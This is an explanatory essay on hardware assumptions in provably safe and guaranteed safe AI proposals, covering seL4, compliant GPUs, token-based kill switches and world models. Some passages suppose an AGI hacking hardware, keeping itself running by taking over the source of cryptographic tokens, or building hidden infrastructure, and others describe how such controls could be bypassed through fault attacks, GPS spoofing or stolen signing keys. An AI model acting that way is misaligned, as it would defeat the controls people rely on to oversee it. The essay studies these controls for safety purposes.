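# Provably compliant hardware in proposals for provably safe AI

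## What does a proof about a computer system leave to the hardware?

Provably safe AI is a group of proposals for controlling advanced AI systems by mathematical proof. Most current safety work relies on training, testing and monitoring, but backers of these proposals want a stronger assurance, a machine-checked argument that a system cannot break certain rules. In the best-known version, *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose chips that would run a program only if it carried a proof that it complies with the rules. They call such chips provably compliant hardware and hold that breaking the rules on one would be physically impossible. A related family of proposals, guaranteed safe AI, offers guarantees relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, and that model can include the assumption that the hardware works.

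Both rely on the hardware, which is hard to prove things about. Proofs in computer science concern descriptions, such as the text of a program or the diagram of a circuit, rather than the physical chip.

A small example helps. A controller in a chemical plant may open a valve only on a signed order from the operator. (A digital signature is a number that the operator computes from the order with a secret key; anyone with the matching public key can check it.) A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, and here it might read:

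*For every time t: if the valve is open at t, then some order m with signature s arrived before t, and Verify(public key, m, s) = true.*

The program calls Verify, opens the valve if the answer is true, and otherwise leaves it shut. The proof first shows that the condition holds when the answer is true, because the program has just tested it, and that a false answer needs no further proof because the valve stays shut. The prover must then show that no other line of the program can move the valve. In a program of thousands of lines, this second part is much longer than the first.

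Anyone can check such a proof with a proof checker, a small program that tests whether each step follows from the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro note that one checker for the Metamath system takes 300 lines of Python. Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, has a small checking kernel. Lean (2026) lists independent versions of it in several languages, so if a bug in one lets a false proof through, another may still catch it. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), a newsletter article, rates prover bugs as far rarer than any other way verified code can fail. But the checker also runs on a processor, and when Tegmark and Omohundro say that checking proofs takes little computation, they add that it happens on "extremely reliable hardware".

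The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. According to the notes for CS 161, a university course in computer security, a part lies outside the base if it can misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating the security goal. The controller's pressure display is outside the base if something stops the display program from writing to the valve, but whatever stops it is then in the base. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists three groups of things in the base: the specification, the verification tools, and whatever the program runs on, from libraries down to hardware.

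A program that has been proved correct can still fail because of a bug in the layers beneath it. In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described an AI agent's attack on a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The agent fed the library malformed input across 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code beneath every compiled Lean program. Lean released a fix on 14 April.

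### From source code to silicon

The valve program rests on a stack of layers, and most of them are not software.

A proof about source code, in C for example, uses a mathematical definition of each statement, so it assumes that the compiler will produce instructions (machine code) with the same effect. A proof about the machine code doesn't need that assumption, but it depends on the instruction set architecture (ISA), the specification of the processor's instructions, registers and memory as they appear to software. The valve program needs little from the ISA. The compare instruction must compare values correctly, the branch must follow the result, and each memory cell must hold the value the program last stored there.

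The ISA specifies what each instruction does, but not how the processor does it. The processor's designers specify that at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the circuit as registers and the logic between them, usually in Verilog or VHDL. Anyone who reasons from the ISA assumes that this circuit, which may work on many instructions at once, has the same effect as executing them one by one. Researchers have proved this assumption for some processors.

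A synthesis tool then converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and their connections. Anyone who relies on the RTL assumes that the tool preserved the logic, and chip companies routinely check that it did. Designers are used to formal tools that guarantee a match between gates and RTL, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Is ESL Formal Verification An Oxymoron?*. An engineer who reasons from the netlist treats each gate as a perfect Boolean function whose output settles before the next tick of the clock. Whether it settles in time depends on the layout, the drawing of transistors and wires, because signals take longer to travel through longer wires. The layout designer assumes that the factory will make what the drawing shows, with no connection missing and nothing added. The fabricated chip behaves digitally only while its transistors stay within certain voltages, temperatures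 and levels of radiation.

In principle, one can prove that each layer of a computer's design, down to the layout, agrees with the one above, because every layer is a text or a drawing. No proof can cover the chip itself, which people can observe and measure but not verify. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made this point in the late 1980s about Viper, a microprocessor from a research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence. Promotional material advertised a proof that the chip conformed to its specification. Cohn had done the proofs herself, and *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains that they related one abstract description of Viper to another. She had not finished the register-transfer level and knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level. She saw the same gap between the specification and what the designers intended, which is not a formula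 either.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about a program in the abstract could guarantee anything about the program running in the world. Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof assistants at Cambridge, replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that this objection applies only to people who would give up testing altogether. But he accepts the facts behind it. In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (2025), he writes that models of hardware assume digital behaviour and leave out gate delays and overheating. Even a model refined down to particle physics would still be a model. The two therefore disagree less about where proof stops than about how much that matters, and Paulson relies on testing to cover the rest. Testing works fairly well against ordinary wear and chance failures, but less well against an opponent who looks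 for untested cases.

### The assumptions behind seL4

The standard example of a large software proof is the one for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. On the valve controller, seL4 would stop a hijacked network program from reaching the valve. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code meets its specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. For some configurations, the project no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool checks the compiled binary against the C code. It is not quite clear how many configurations this covers. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced such a proof for RISC-V processors, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* now lists binary correctness for a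 single Arm board, the Sabre Lite.

What remains is set out in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- The caches and the TLB (the processor's store of recent address translations) work as advertised, and the assembly code manages them properly.
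- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has loaded the kernel and put it into a consistent initial state.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team proved the conditions that it thinks necessary for this, but the proof tool does not force that list to be complete.
- No device with direct memory access (DMA), which can read and write memory without going through the processor, misbehaves.
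- The model contains every channel through which information can leak. This matters only for the confidentiality proof, and the project says outright that it is false, since timing channels lie outside the model.

According to the configurations page, no verified configuration covers debugging interfaces or the unit that translates addresses for devices. Direct memory access (DMA) is a serious concern for the valve because a network card that can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the kernel or the result of the signature check.

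The seL4 project names two further assumptions, that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but advises anyone worried about them to worry about the first list instead. The record supports that advice. The project itself reports no functional-correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that rests on hardware assumptions. Outside researchers have found a similar pattern in other systems. Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems for more than eight months and found 16 bugs: two in specifications, three in the tools, and eleven in the thin layer of code between the verified part and the operating system. They found none in the proven protocols. Their study excluded hardware, so their count does not measure how often hardware fails.

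### Three failures behind one word

Each of these systems came with a proof, and the word can hide three quite different ways of being wrong about the world.

The specification may be wrong. Under the valve rule above, an eavesdropper who records Monday's signed order and sends it again on Friday opens the valve, and the theorem stays true because a valid order did arrive. Specialists make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) examines a formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys. One function in it rounded with the constant 1664 instead of 2^(d−1), where d is a number of bits, so at d = 1 it turned 0 into 832 instead of 0. The program itself was correct, but nobody noticed the error in the specification because the build accepted the proof linking the two without checking it. Symbolic Software is in an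 open quarrel with Cryspen, the company behind the code. But Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, concedes the general point in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which records that HACL*, an older verified library, twice had bugs in its specifications in nine years of use.

A proof's model of the hardware may omit or misstate something that every correctly made chip does. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes an example from the seL4 kernel. In 2012 the seL4 team completed a proof that isolated programs could not pass information to each other through the kernel. The team warned that the proof might miss a piece of processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month a colleague, Anna Lyons, found one, a marker that Arm processors keep for certain paired load and store instructions. The kernel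 did not clear the marker when switching between programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another. The chips worked as Arm had designed them, but the model omitted the marker because the kernel had no use for it. The Spectre attacks of 2018 exploited the same kind of gap, in how processors run instructions past a branch before determining its outcome.

A gap between a formal model and the hardware can matter for one proof and not for another. Arm's manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN", meaning they can vary from moment to moment, but one formal model of the ISA represents them all by a single fixed value. Murray and van Oorschot judge this harmless for a proof that programs stay isolated. However, the same model would let someone prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false of real chips. Models can also contain errors that the hardware does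 not, as Cohn found when examining the formal models of the Viper chip.

Lastly, a particular chip may differ from the model even if the model correctly describes a working chip. It may have a manufacturing defect or be too hot, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or someone may have altered it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program disturbs neighbouring memory cells just by reading some rows repeatedly. Improving the model, which would have fixed seL4's missing marker, does not fix a faulty chip, so someone has to examine, test or shield the chip itself.

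### Random faults and chosen ones

A claim of security also needs an attacker model, which states what attackers can observe, what they can do and what resources they have. The model for the valve might say that the attacker can read and send any network message but cannot forge a signature or touch the circuit board. The assumption about signatures is unproven because, as Paulson notes, nobody knows how to show that a particular encryption method is unbreakable. If an attacker gets into the plant and tampers with the board, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the plant. Limits on the attacker are often implicit in the model of the system. One isolation proof for Arm processors models registers and memory but no clock, so it holds only against attackers who cannot measure time. Murray and van Oorschot see a moral hazard in this, because someone struggling to complete a proof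 can always do so by assuming a weaker attacker.

How much a hardware fault matters depends on the attacker model. If a cosmic ray flips one random bit in a controller that holds a billion, the chance that it hits the bit recording whether the signature was valid is one in a billion. Engineers reduce such risks further by duplication. Viper, for instance, stopped when it detected an error in itself, so that several could run side by side. If three controllers vote, each gives a wrong answer with probability p in a given hour, and their faults are independent, then the majority is wrong with a probability of about 3p². For p = one in a million, that is about three in a trillion.

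An attacker who can cause faults invalidates both parts of that calculation. The attacker can target the one bit that matters, or the moment when the processor decides whether to branch, and can hit two controllers in the same way, so their faults are no longer independent. The attacker can also repeat the attack. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of working, the probability of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is over 99 per cent, and the valve has to open only once. An engineer can therefore learn very little about this risk from how often chips fail in normal use. The risk depends on what equipment the attacker needs, how close the attacker must get, and whether anything stops the attack after the first few hundred failures.

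seL4's list puts both cases under one heading, hardware that works correctly. Measured failure rates can support the part about operating conditions. The part about tampering needs an argument about who might try and what it would cost them.

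## What do Tegmark and Omohundro demand of hardware?

Tegmark and Omohundro want designs that would stay secure against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. They expect any AGI to hack computers as well as the best human hackers do. The seL4 team assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, but Tegmark and Omohundro think this assumption is unsafe against an AGI, so they also want proofs of physical security.

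### Five definitions

Their broadest term, provably compliant system (PCS), covers any hardware, software or social system, or any mix of these, that provably meets certain formal specifications. Proof-carrying code (PCC) is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, so anyone can check the proof before running the program. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis for modest properties such as type safety, which rules out mistaking one kind of data for another. Tegmark and Omohundro think it can now cover much more demanding properties, because machine learning can find proofs that are too complex for people to create.

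A provable contract is a formal rule that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. The idea generalises smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that carry out a transaction when set conditions hold. The valve rule from the chemical plant would become a provable contract if a secure chip controlled the valve's motor and powered it only after checking the operator's signature. A provable meta-contract restricts how people may create or change other contracts. It might fix a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to obey local law, and at the highest level it might encode basic human values. The scheme would hardly work without meta-contracts, because rules need correcting (the valve rule let anyone replay Monday's order on Friday) and anyone free to rewrite a rule could get around it.

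Provably compliant hardware (PCH) is hardware governed by a provable contract. A compliant graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, could run only proof-carrying code (PCC) that meets the GPU's specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this restriction to a law of nature, in that the chip could no more run non-compliant code than a perpetual motion machine could exist.

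Tegmark and Omohundro want many kinds of hardware, not just GPUs, to operate only when given a proof of safety. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. Under their plan, the design software, data centre, chip factory, DNA synthesiser and drone would each require such a proof, so the group would have to get past all of them. They give priority to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run AGI and the factories and supply chains behind them. The law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in these checks, much as it requires drug companies to prove a drug is safe before selling it, except that enforcement would be automatic.

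Omohundro had been working towards this for a decade. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he compared the problem to building a stone arch, which is stable once complete but which ancient builders had to support on a wooden form during construction. For AI, he proposed that the support be a series of systems, each limited and provably safe, that would help people design a more powerful successor and prove it safe. He also wanted infrastructure that would detect dangerous systems and stop them. His paper *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* likewise treats building provably safe systems and stopping harmful ones as separate tasks. In the 2023 scheme, PCC does the first and PCH does the second. In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro traces the scheme's contracts to an article he wrote in 2014, which suggested that cryptocurrencies and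 smart contracts could keep AI systems to legal and safety rules.

### Submitting a program

Tegmark and Omohundro do not spell out a protocol, but most of it follows from their definitions. Suppose a company wants to run a program on a compliant GPU in a data centre.

1. The GPU already holds a specification, S, which a regulator or standards body has written. The company cannot supply its own, because anyone can prove that a harmful program meets a harmful specification.
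2. The company submits its program, C, with a proof, P. An AI system that nobody trusts may have written both.
3. A proof checker goes through P and confirms that its last line states that running C satisfies S. It must be exactly this C, or the company could attach a sound proof about some other program.
4. If P passes, the GPU runs C. The operating system can remember the result, so the same program starts without a check next time.
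5. If P contains a bad step, or there is no P, the GPU does not run C.

A refusal does not mean that C is dangerous, because the hardware also refuses harmless programs that lack a proof. To run C, the company must find a proof or change the program. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand the proof. People need to understand only the specification and the checker, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

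The GPU may not have to check the proof itself. The plan also includes operating systems, written as PCC, that refuse to run programs without a proof. A provable contract can accept a digital signature or a zero-knowledge proof (a short certificate that a statement is true, which reveals nothing else). Checking a signature from a proof-checking service is much simpler for a chip than checking the proof, but anyone who steals the service's signing key can get any program past the chip.

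Either way, the procedure works only if the hardware meets four conditions. No program can start without going through the check. The code C in memory must not change after the check. Nobody can replace S or the checker with another version. Finally, the chip's instructions must behave as the proof P assumes, because otherwise P does not apply to that chip.

### Correctness and enforcement

Tegmark and Omohundro make two different demands under the single phrase "provably compliant hardware". The hardware must meet its own specification (correctness), and it must block code and actions that break the rules (enforcement).

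A chip can meet either demand without meeting the other. A processor whose circuit has been proved correct will still run a computer virus, because its specification requires it to execute whatever instructions it receives. A games console that runs only signed games enforces a rule, even if nobody has proved anything about its chip. The definition of PCH includes only the enforcement demand, since it requires a contract to govern the hardware but leaves open how anyone would know that the hardware obeys it. But enforcement is unreliable without correctness. If a fault causes an error in one of the checker's comparisons, the chip may accept an invalid proof, and if a bit of C flips after the check, the GPU runs a program that the proof doesn't cover.

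Tegmark and Omohundro discuss correctness at the end of the paper, in a list of challenge problems for other researchers. The most basic problem is to develop a formalism for provably compliant hardware to match the one that already exists for software. They note that any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation, so the task is to bound the approximation error and use that bound to limit the system's behaviour. For example, if a designer can show that a gate's output stays within 0.1 volts of its nominal 1 volt, and the next gate reads anything above 0.6 volts as a 1, then the digital description of the wire between them is safe to use. Tegmark and Omohundro want such bounds for whole devices, including locks, motors and DNA synthesisers.

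The other hardware problems concern attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the security of the whole system depends on the hardware that checks proofs, and they would like a proof that this hardware detects "every physically possible attack". Because a chip detects an intrusion only through its sensors, they also want sensors whose readings others can rely on, perhaps by checking several against each other. They want chips designed so that an inspector can find hidden flaws, such as a backdoor built from a tiny capacitor. Lastly, they want networks of contracts that provably survive the loss of some members. For this they build on the mathematician John von Neumann's work on making reliable machines from unreliable parts. He treated failures as random, and they want to include failures that an attacker chooses.

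Tegmark and Omohundro have only defined the enforcing chip, and it depends on a correct chip that still has to be developed through research. They acknowledge that some components of their proposal do not yet exist.

### Expiry dates, fences and tokens

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest some uses for compliant hardware that are much simpler than checking a proof that a program is safe. "Mortal AI" is code with an expiry date, after which compliant hardware will not run it. This requires a clock that nobody can set back. "Geofenced AI" runs only in permitted places, and the hardware checks its location with a GPS module. They say that this could provably guarantee non-proliferation, which seems too strong, because a GPS receiver can work perfectly and still report the wrong place. It calculates its position from radio signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate, so a proof about the receiver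 would have to assume that the signals are genuine.

"Throttled AI" needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its machines. If the tokens expire soon after issue, the regulator has a kill switch, because the machines halt once the supply stops. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to laboratory bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape.

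The throttling idea came from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. In *Crypto-fed Computation*, a 2022 post, he sketched several versions but warned that this was not his area of expertise. In one, the chip must destroy tokens from its digital wallet before it can perform a certain number of operations. Aguirre was unsure how the chip could verify that it had spent the tokens, since an attacker might intercept the payment and fake the confirmation. In another, the chip sends signed requests to a separate controller, which approves or refuses the next batch of operations. The chip's communication software would then have to be provably secure against tampering.

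His simplest version uses hashes, which are fixed-length values that are easy to compute from a key but infeasible to reverse. The manufacturer builds a list of hashes into the chip. Each matching key unlocks a set number of operations and works only once. If a key unlocks 10¹⁸ operations and the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, the chip uses a key every 1,000 seconds, or about 32,000 a year. At 32 bytes each, a year's hashes take up about a megabyte. The drawback is that the chip stops permanently when the list runs out.

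None of these token schemes needs a proof about the program or a definition of safe behaviour, because the chip only counts. That removes much of the difficulty, but an approved project can still use its tokens to do harm. The schemes also need enforcement just as much. Aguirre wanted the keys to be impossible to avoid without altering the chip so heavily that it amounted to remanufacturing it. He also pointed out that an AI could keep itself running by taking over the source of the keys, and that people who dislike the lock can buy chips without one.

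### The argument from completeness

Wanting proofs is one thing, but Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorems). Take a set of axioms T and a statement φ, both in first-order logic. A model of T is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. The theorem is that

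*if φ is true in every model of T, then there is a proof of φ from T.*

Equivalently, if φ has no proof, it is false in at least one model of T. Let φ be a safety property and T a description of a computer. Since even the largest computer has only finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

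It is essential that the machine has finitely many states. In general, the model in which φ fails may be an exotic structure that satisfies the axioms but isn't the intended machine. This cannot happen if T completely describes a finite machine. One can then do without Gödel and list every state the machine can reach from its starting state under any sequence of inputs. If any of these states is unsafe, the path to it is an attack. Otherwise, the list is a proof of safety. Within the model, then, Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a missing proof implies a violation.

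But the list can be too long to write out. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A much shorter proof often exists, for example one showing that only the signature check can ever unlock the valve, but the theorem does not guarantee one. There is some reason to expect that certain safe machines have no short proof, because if they all had one, two classes of computational problems, NP and PSPACE, would be equal, which few complexity theorists believe. So a developer who fails to find a proof has not shown that the machine has a flaw.

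Omohundro gives a reasonable answer to this in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of the approach. He writes that people often object that no method can verify software in general, but that nobody needs to, because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. The 2023 paper supports this with arithmetic. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so dividing a proof into two independent halves makes the search far smaller. If each half is 20 binary symbols long, there are about two million candidates to try (2²⁰ + 2²⁰), against about a trillion (2⁴⁰) for the whole. Designing for easy verification is good advice for new systems, but it does not justify inferring from a missing proof that a system is flawed.

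A violation in the model also doesn't mean that an attacker can bring it about. Suppose that the safety property is "nobody without the operator's secret key can open the valve". This property is false, and so has no proof, because an attacker might guess the key. But if the key is 256 random bits, the chance of guessing it in one attempt is about one in 10⁷⁷, which is too small for even an AGI to succeed by luck. The same is true of every contract that relies on signatures, including those that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Cryptographers therefore prove a weaker claim, that an attacker with limited computing power has at most a tiny probability of success, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs of this kind for hardware. But such proofs bound a risk under assumptions, whereas the argument from completeness was meant to show that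 a violation must be impossible.

The blogger Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the paper sympathetically, thought this part went "a bit too far" for another reason: people will rarely ask for exactly the safety properties they need. They may ask for too much, in which case a missing proof isn't evidence of danger, or too little, in which case a proof doesn't make them safe.

Finally, the theorem covers only what T describes. If T leaves out the chip's power consumption, neither a proof from T nor a failure to find one shows whether the chip resists an attack that reads secrets from its power supply. A weaker claim still holds despite these limits. Where designers have proved that a chip has some property, an attacker restricted to what T describes cannot violate that property.

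### Training on hardware that refuses

McCluskey's main reaction was that the proposal made it impossible to train new AIs on high-end GPUs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They still want neural networks to do the learning. Other AI tools would then extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. But training a network requires running it many times before anything can be extracted, so a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code could not train the network from which that code is supposed to come.

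One solution is to give training its own specification, and Tegmark and Omohundro do speak of "risk-commensurate" specifications. McCluskey suggests that it might have to include a proof that no information about the network can leave the training run except through the process that proves the network safe. He thought this far beyond his own abilities, though perhaps not beyond those of a future AI. Timing channels already undermine this kind of confidentiality proof for seL4. The solution therefore preserves the enforcement demand but makes the correctness demand harder to meet, since the chip must have no leak that its formal model omits. McCluskey also noted that developers could no longer experiment with an unproven network to learn why the proof had failed.

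Omohundro's reply to the review mainly addressed a related worry, that the scheme relies on trustworthy AI. He wrote that it does not, because anybody can produce a proof and others can check it without trusting the producer, so untrusted AIs can do much of the work. That is correct, but it leaves open what hardware those AIs would run on.

*Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, set out the programme again in 2024. In the discussion that followed, Omohundro wrote that there is no need to constrain the complex AI that generates a solution. It must instead produce a program or control policy with a proof of safety, and if it can't, it has "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". In this version, the GPU may run anything, and the DNA synthesiser or drone refuses to act without a proof. This meets McCluskey's objection, but it gives up refusal at the GPU, which is still part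 of the optimistic scenario in *Provably Safe AI*, where manufacturers change GPUs so that they execute only constrained models.

Which version they mean matters because, if only dangerous devices refuse an unproven AI, it can still act through any device or person that no contract guards. A reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* suggested that a hostile AGI would build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge". The end states he envisions require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous.

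### How certain is certain?

McCluskey also complained of mildly conflicting messages about how much certainty Tegmark and Omohundro were aiming for, and the paper does contain them. In the definitions, they write that it is "provably physically impossible" for a system to violate its contract. In the challenge problems, they hope that the design of the proof-checking hardware will "ideally" be provably safe against specified levels of attack, and they ask for ways of increasing the reliability of sensors. A contract that depends on a sensor cannot be more certain than the sensor is. McCluskey considered the uncertainty about hardware a fairly minor issue, but the claim of mathematical certainty made him uncomfortable. Omohundro replied that he was looking for an absolute foundation of trust, and that only mathematical proof and the laws of physics offer absolute guarantees.

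In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) distinguished proof in the weak sense of persuading a judge from proof in the strong sense of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". Yet his policy proposal was to ban AGI without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". A quantitative bound, for example that a device fails less than once in a million years of use, still allows for failure.

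Omohundro later made the strong claim more precise. In the discussion of the list of projects he posted with Goldhaber, he accepted that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. He added that for the most critical infrastructure, that class should include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. This position is consistent, but the proof would have to cover everything that anyone could physically do to the chip.

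By 2025 Omohundro was relying less on trusted hardware. In *Regulating AGI*, he notes that hardware is expensive to replace, that an adversary who has a chip can probe and alter it with tools such as electron microscopes, and that large data centres at least have guards and fences. He therefore favours arrangements in which only some of the machines need to be trustworthy. An untrusted AI on untrusted hardware in an untrusted country can send back an answer with a proof, and a trusted machine elsewhere can check it. Contracts can run on blockchains as well as on secure chips. He also suggests that software could make up for some faulty hardware by provably avoiding the patterns of memory access that cause Rowhammer errors. He says the hardware that checks the results and acts on them must still be secure. For example, a trustworthy synthesiser is still needed to refuse a DNA order that a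 blockchain has recorded as breaking the rules.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk with the same title as his earlier one, concentrated on software. In the method he now calls "vericoding", a person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both the program and the proof. In his team's tests, AI succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The tests measured how easily AI can produce proof-carrying code, which was one of the main doubts about the 2023 scheme. They did not address whether a chip can be made to refuse to run code without a proof, and without such chips a proof constrains only the people who choose to run the verified program.

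## How do guaranteed-safe AI proposals treat hardware?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with fifteen other researchers, makes a broader proposal that does not depend on special chips. Its guaranteed safe (GS) AI approach gives an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the system never breaks a rule, or that the probability of it doing so is at most one in a million.

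### A model, a specification and a verifier

Besides the AI itself, a GS AI system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which establishes how far the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

Without a world model, a proof can cover the AI's outputs but not their effects. Suppose an AI runs the cooling system of a chemical plant, and the specification requires that the reactor have at most a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding 200 °C in a given year. A proof that the AI meets this specification needs equations for how the reactor heats up, how quickly coolant flows when a valve opens, and how far off the thermometer can be.

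Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version of the definition:

- The AI is a policy, π, which takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action.
- The world model, m, takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- The specification, ψ, assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the reactor stays below 200 °C.
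- The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, here 0.9999 to 1.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. For example, nobody knows how likely an operator is to press each button, so the model can include every possibility, and the proof must hold for all of them.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. At Level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound, certain to be correct, on the probability of failure. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The strongest bound is a formal proof that the probability of failure is zero, but only "relative to the world model".

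### Where the chip appears

The informal definition says a GS AI system consists of an AI agent and "other physical, hardware, and software components", and the guarantee covers them together. But in the formal definition, the AI is a mathematical function, π, and nothing represents the processor that computes it. If a flipped bit makes the processor output a different action, the plant is running a different policy, for which there is no proof.

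A designer could close this gap by including the processor in the world model, which would describe how the processor might distort the AI's decisions, or by proving separately that the processor computes π. The paper allows both approaches, as well as simply assuming that the hardware works.

One of its examples is an AI that allocates computing power in a data centre with many customers. The specification requires efficient allocation, compliance with the law (including any caps on computing power) and protection against break-ins. The world model is the shared computing system with "tenant isolation, resource allocation, and cryptographically secured hardware". The proof would therefore depend on the hardware being secure and on customers being unable to reach each other's data. If a flaw in the chip let one customer read another's memory, the proof would no longer apply.

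This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of a world model, which should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A flaw that lets intruders in is relevant to a specification about break-ins, so a careful designer would have to model how the hardware can fail. The example is only a few lines long, though, and "secured hardware" may be shorthand for such a model.

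The paper also presents Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant systems as a "complementary approach", with specifications all the way down to the physical level. It notes that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. To prevent this, engineers would start with simple devices such as sensors, actuators, memory and microprocessors. Each device would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, which would include a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these devices into larger systems, and verifying a larger system would include verifying all its parts.

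In another example, an AI engineer replaces existing software and hardware with versions it has proved free of bugs. Here guaranteed-safe AI produces the proven hardware, so that hardware does not have to exist beforehand.

Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", so its contributors do not divide neatly into people who trust hardware and people who want it proved. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" treats the various approaches as a portfolio that one system can mix, with stronger models for its engineered parts than for the people around it. It ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 model has been formally verified to follow from the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. The paper suggests Level 5 for sensors, which is puzzling because sensors are broken in some possible worlds. It has no separate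 scale for hardware, so a system could have a Level 9 verifier and a processor that is trusted without proof.

Critics of GS AI object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reply for hardware, because a regulator who sees "cryptographically secured hardware" listed as an assumption can ask for evidence. But designers can write down only the assumptions they know they are making; the seL4 team, for example, could not list the Arm marker until a colleague found it.

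### A probability for the model's mistakes

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues show how to discount a proof for the chance that its model is wrong. Suppose that the specification covers n steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

*P(the specification holds for all n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.*

At each step, if the model has been right so far, it is right with probability at least 1 − ε. It is therefore right for all of the first n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As long as the model has been right throughout, the proof applies and the specification holds.

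A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes a billion in about three years. For small ε, the bound over n decisions is roughly e^(−nε). If ε is one in a billion (10⁻⁹), the bound for those three years is about 0.37. To be 99.9 per cent sure of all billion decisions, one needs an ε of about one in a trillion (10⁻¹²).

A bound of 0.37 allows up to a 63 per cent chance of an accident at the plant, but for random faults the real chance is usually lower, because the model can be wrong without causing harm, for example when a bit flips in unused memory. Such a small ε is hard to establish by watching the system run. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is at most one in a trillion, an engineer would have to see about three trillion steps without an error, which would take one controller about 9,500 years, or a thousand controllers about nine and a half years. Engineers can shorten the wait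 by testing chips under extra heat or radiation, because random faults follow regular patterns.

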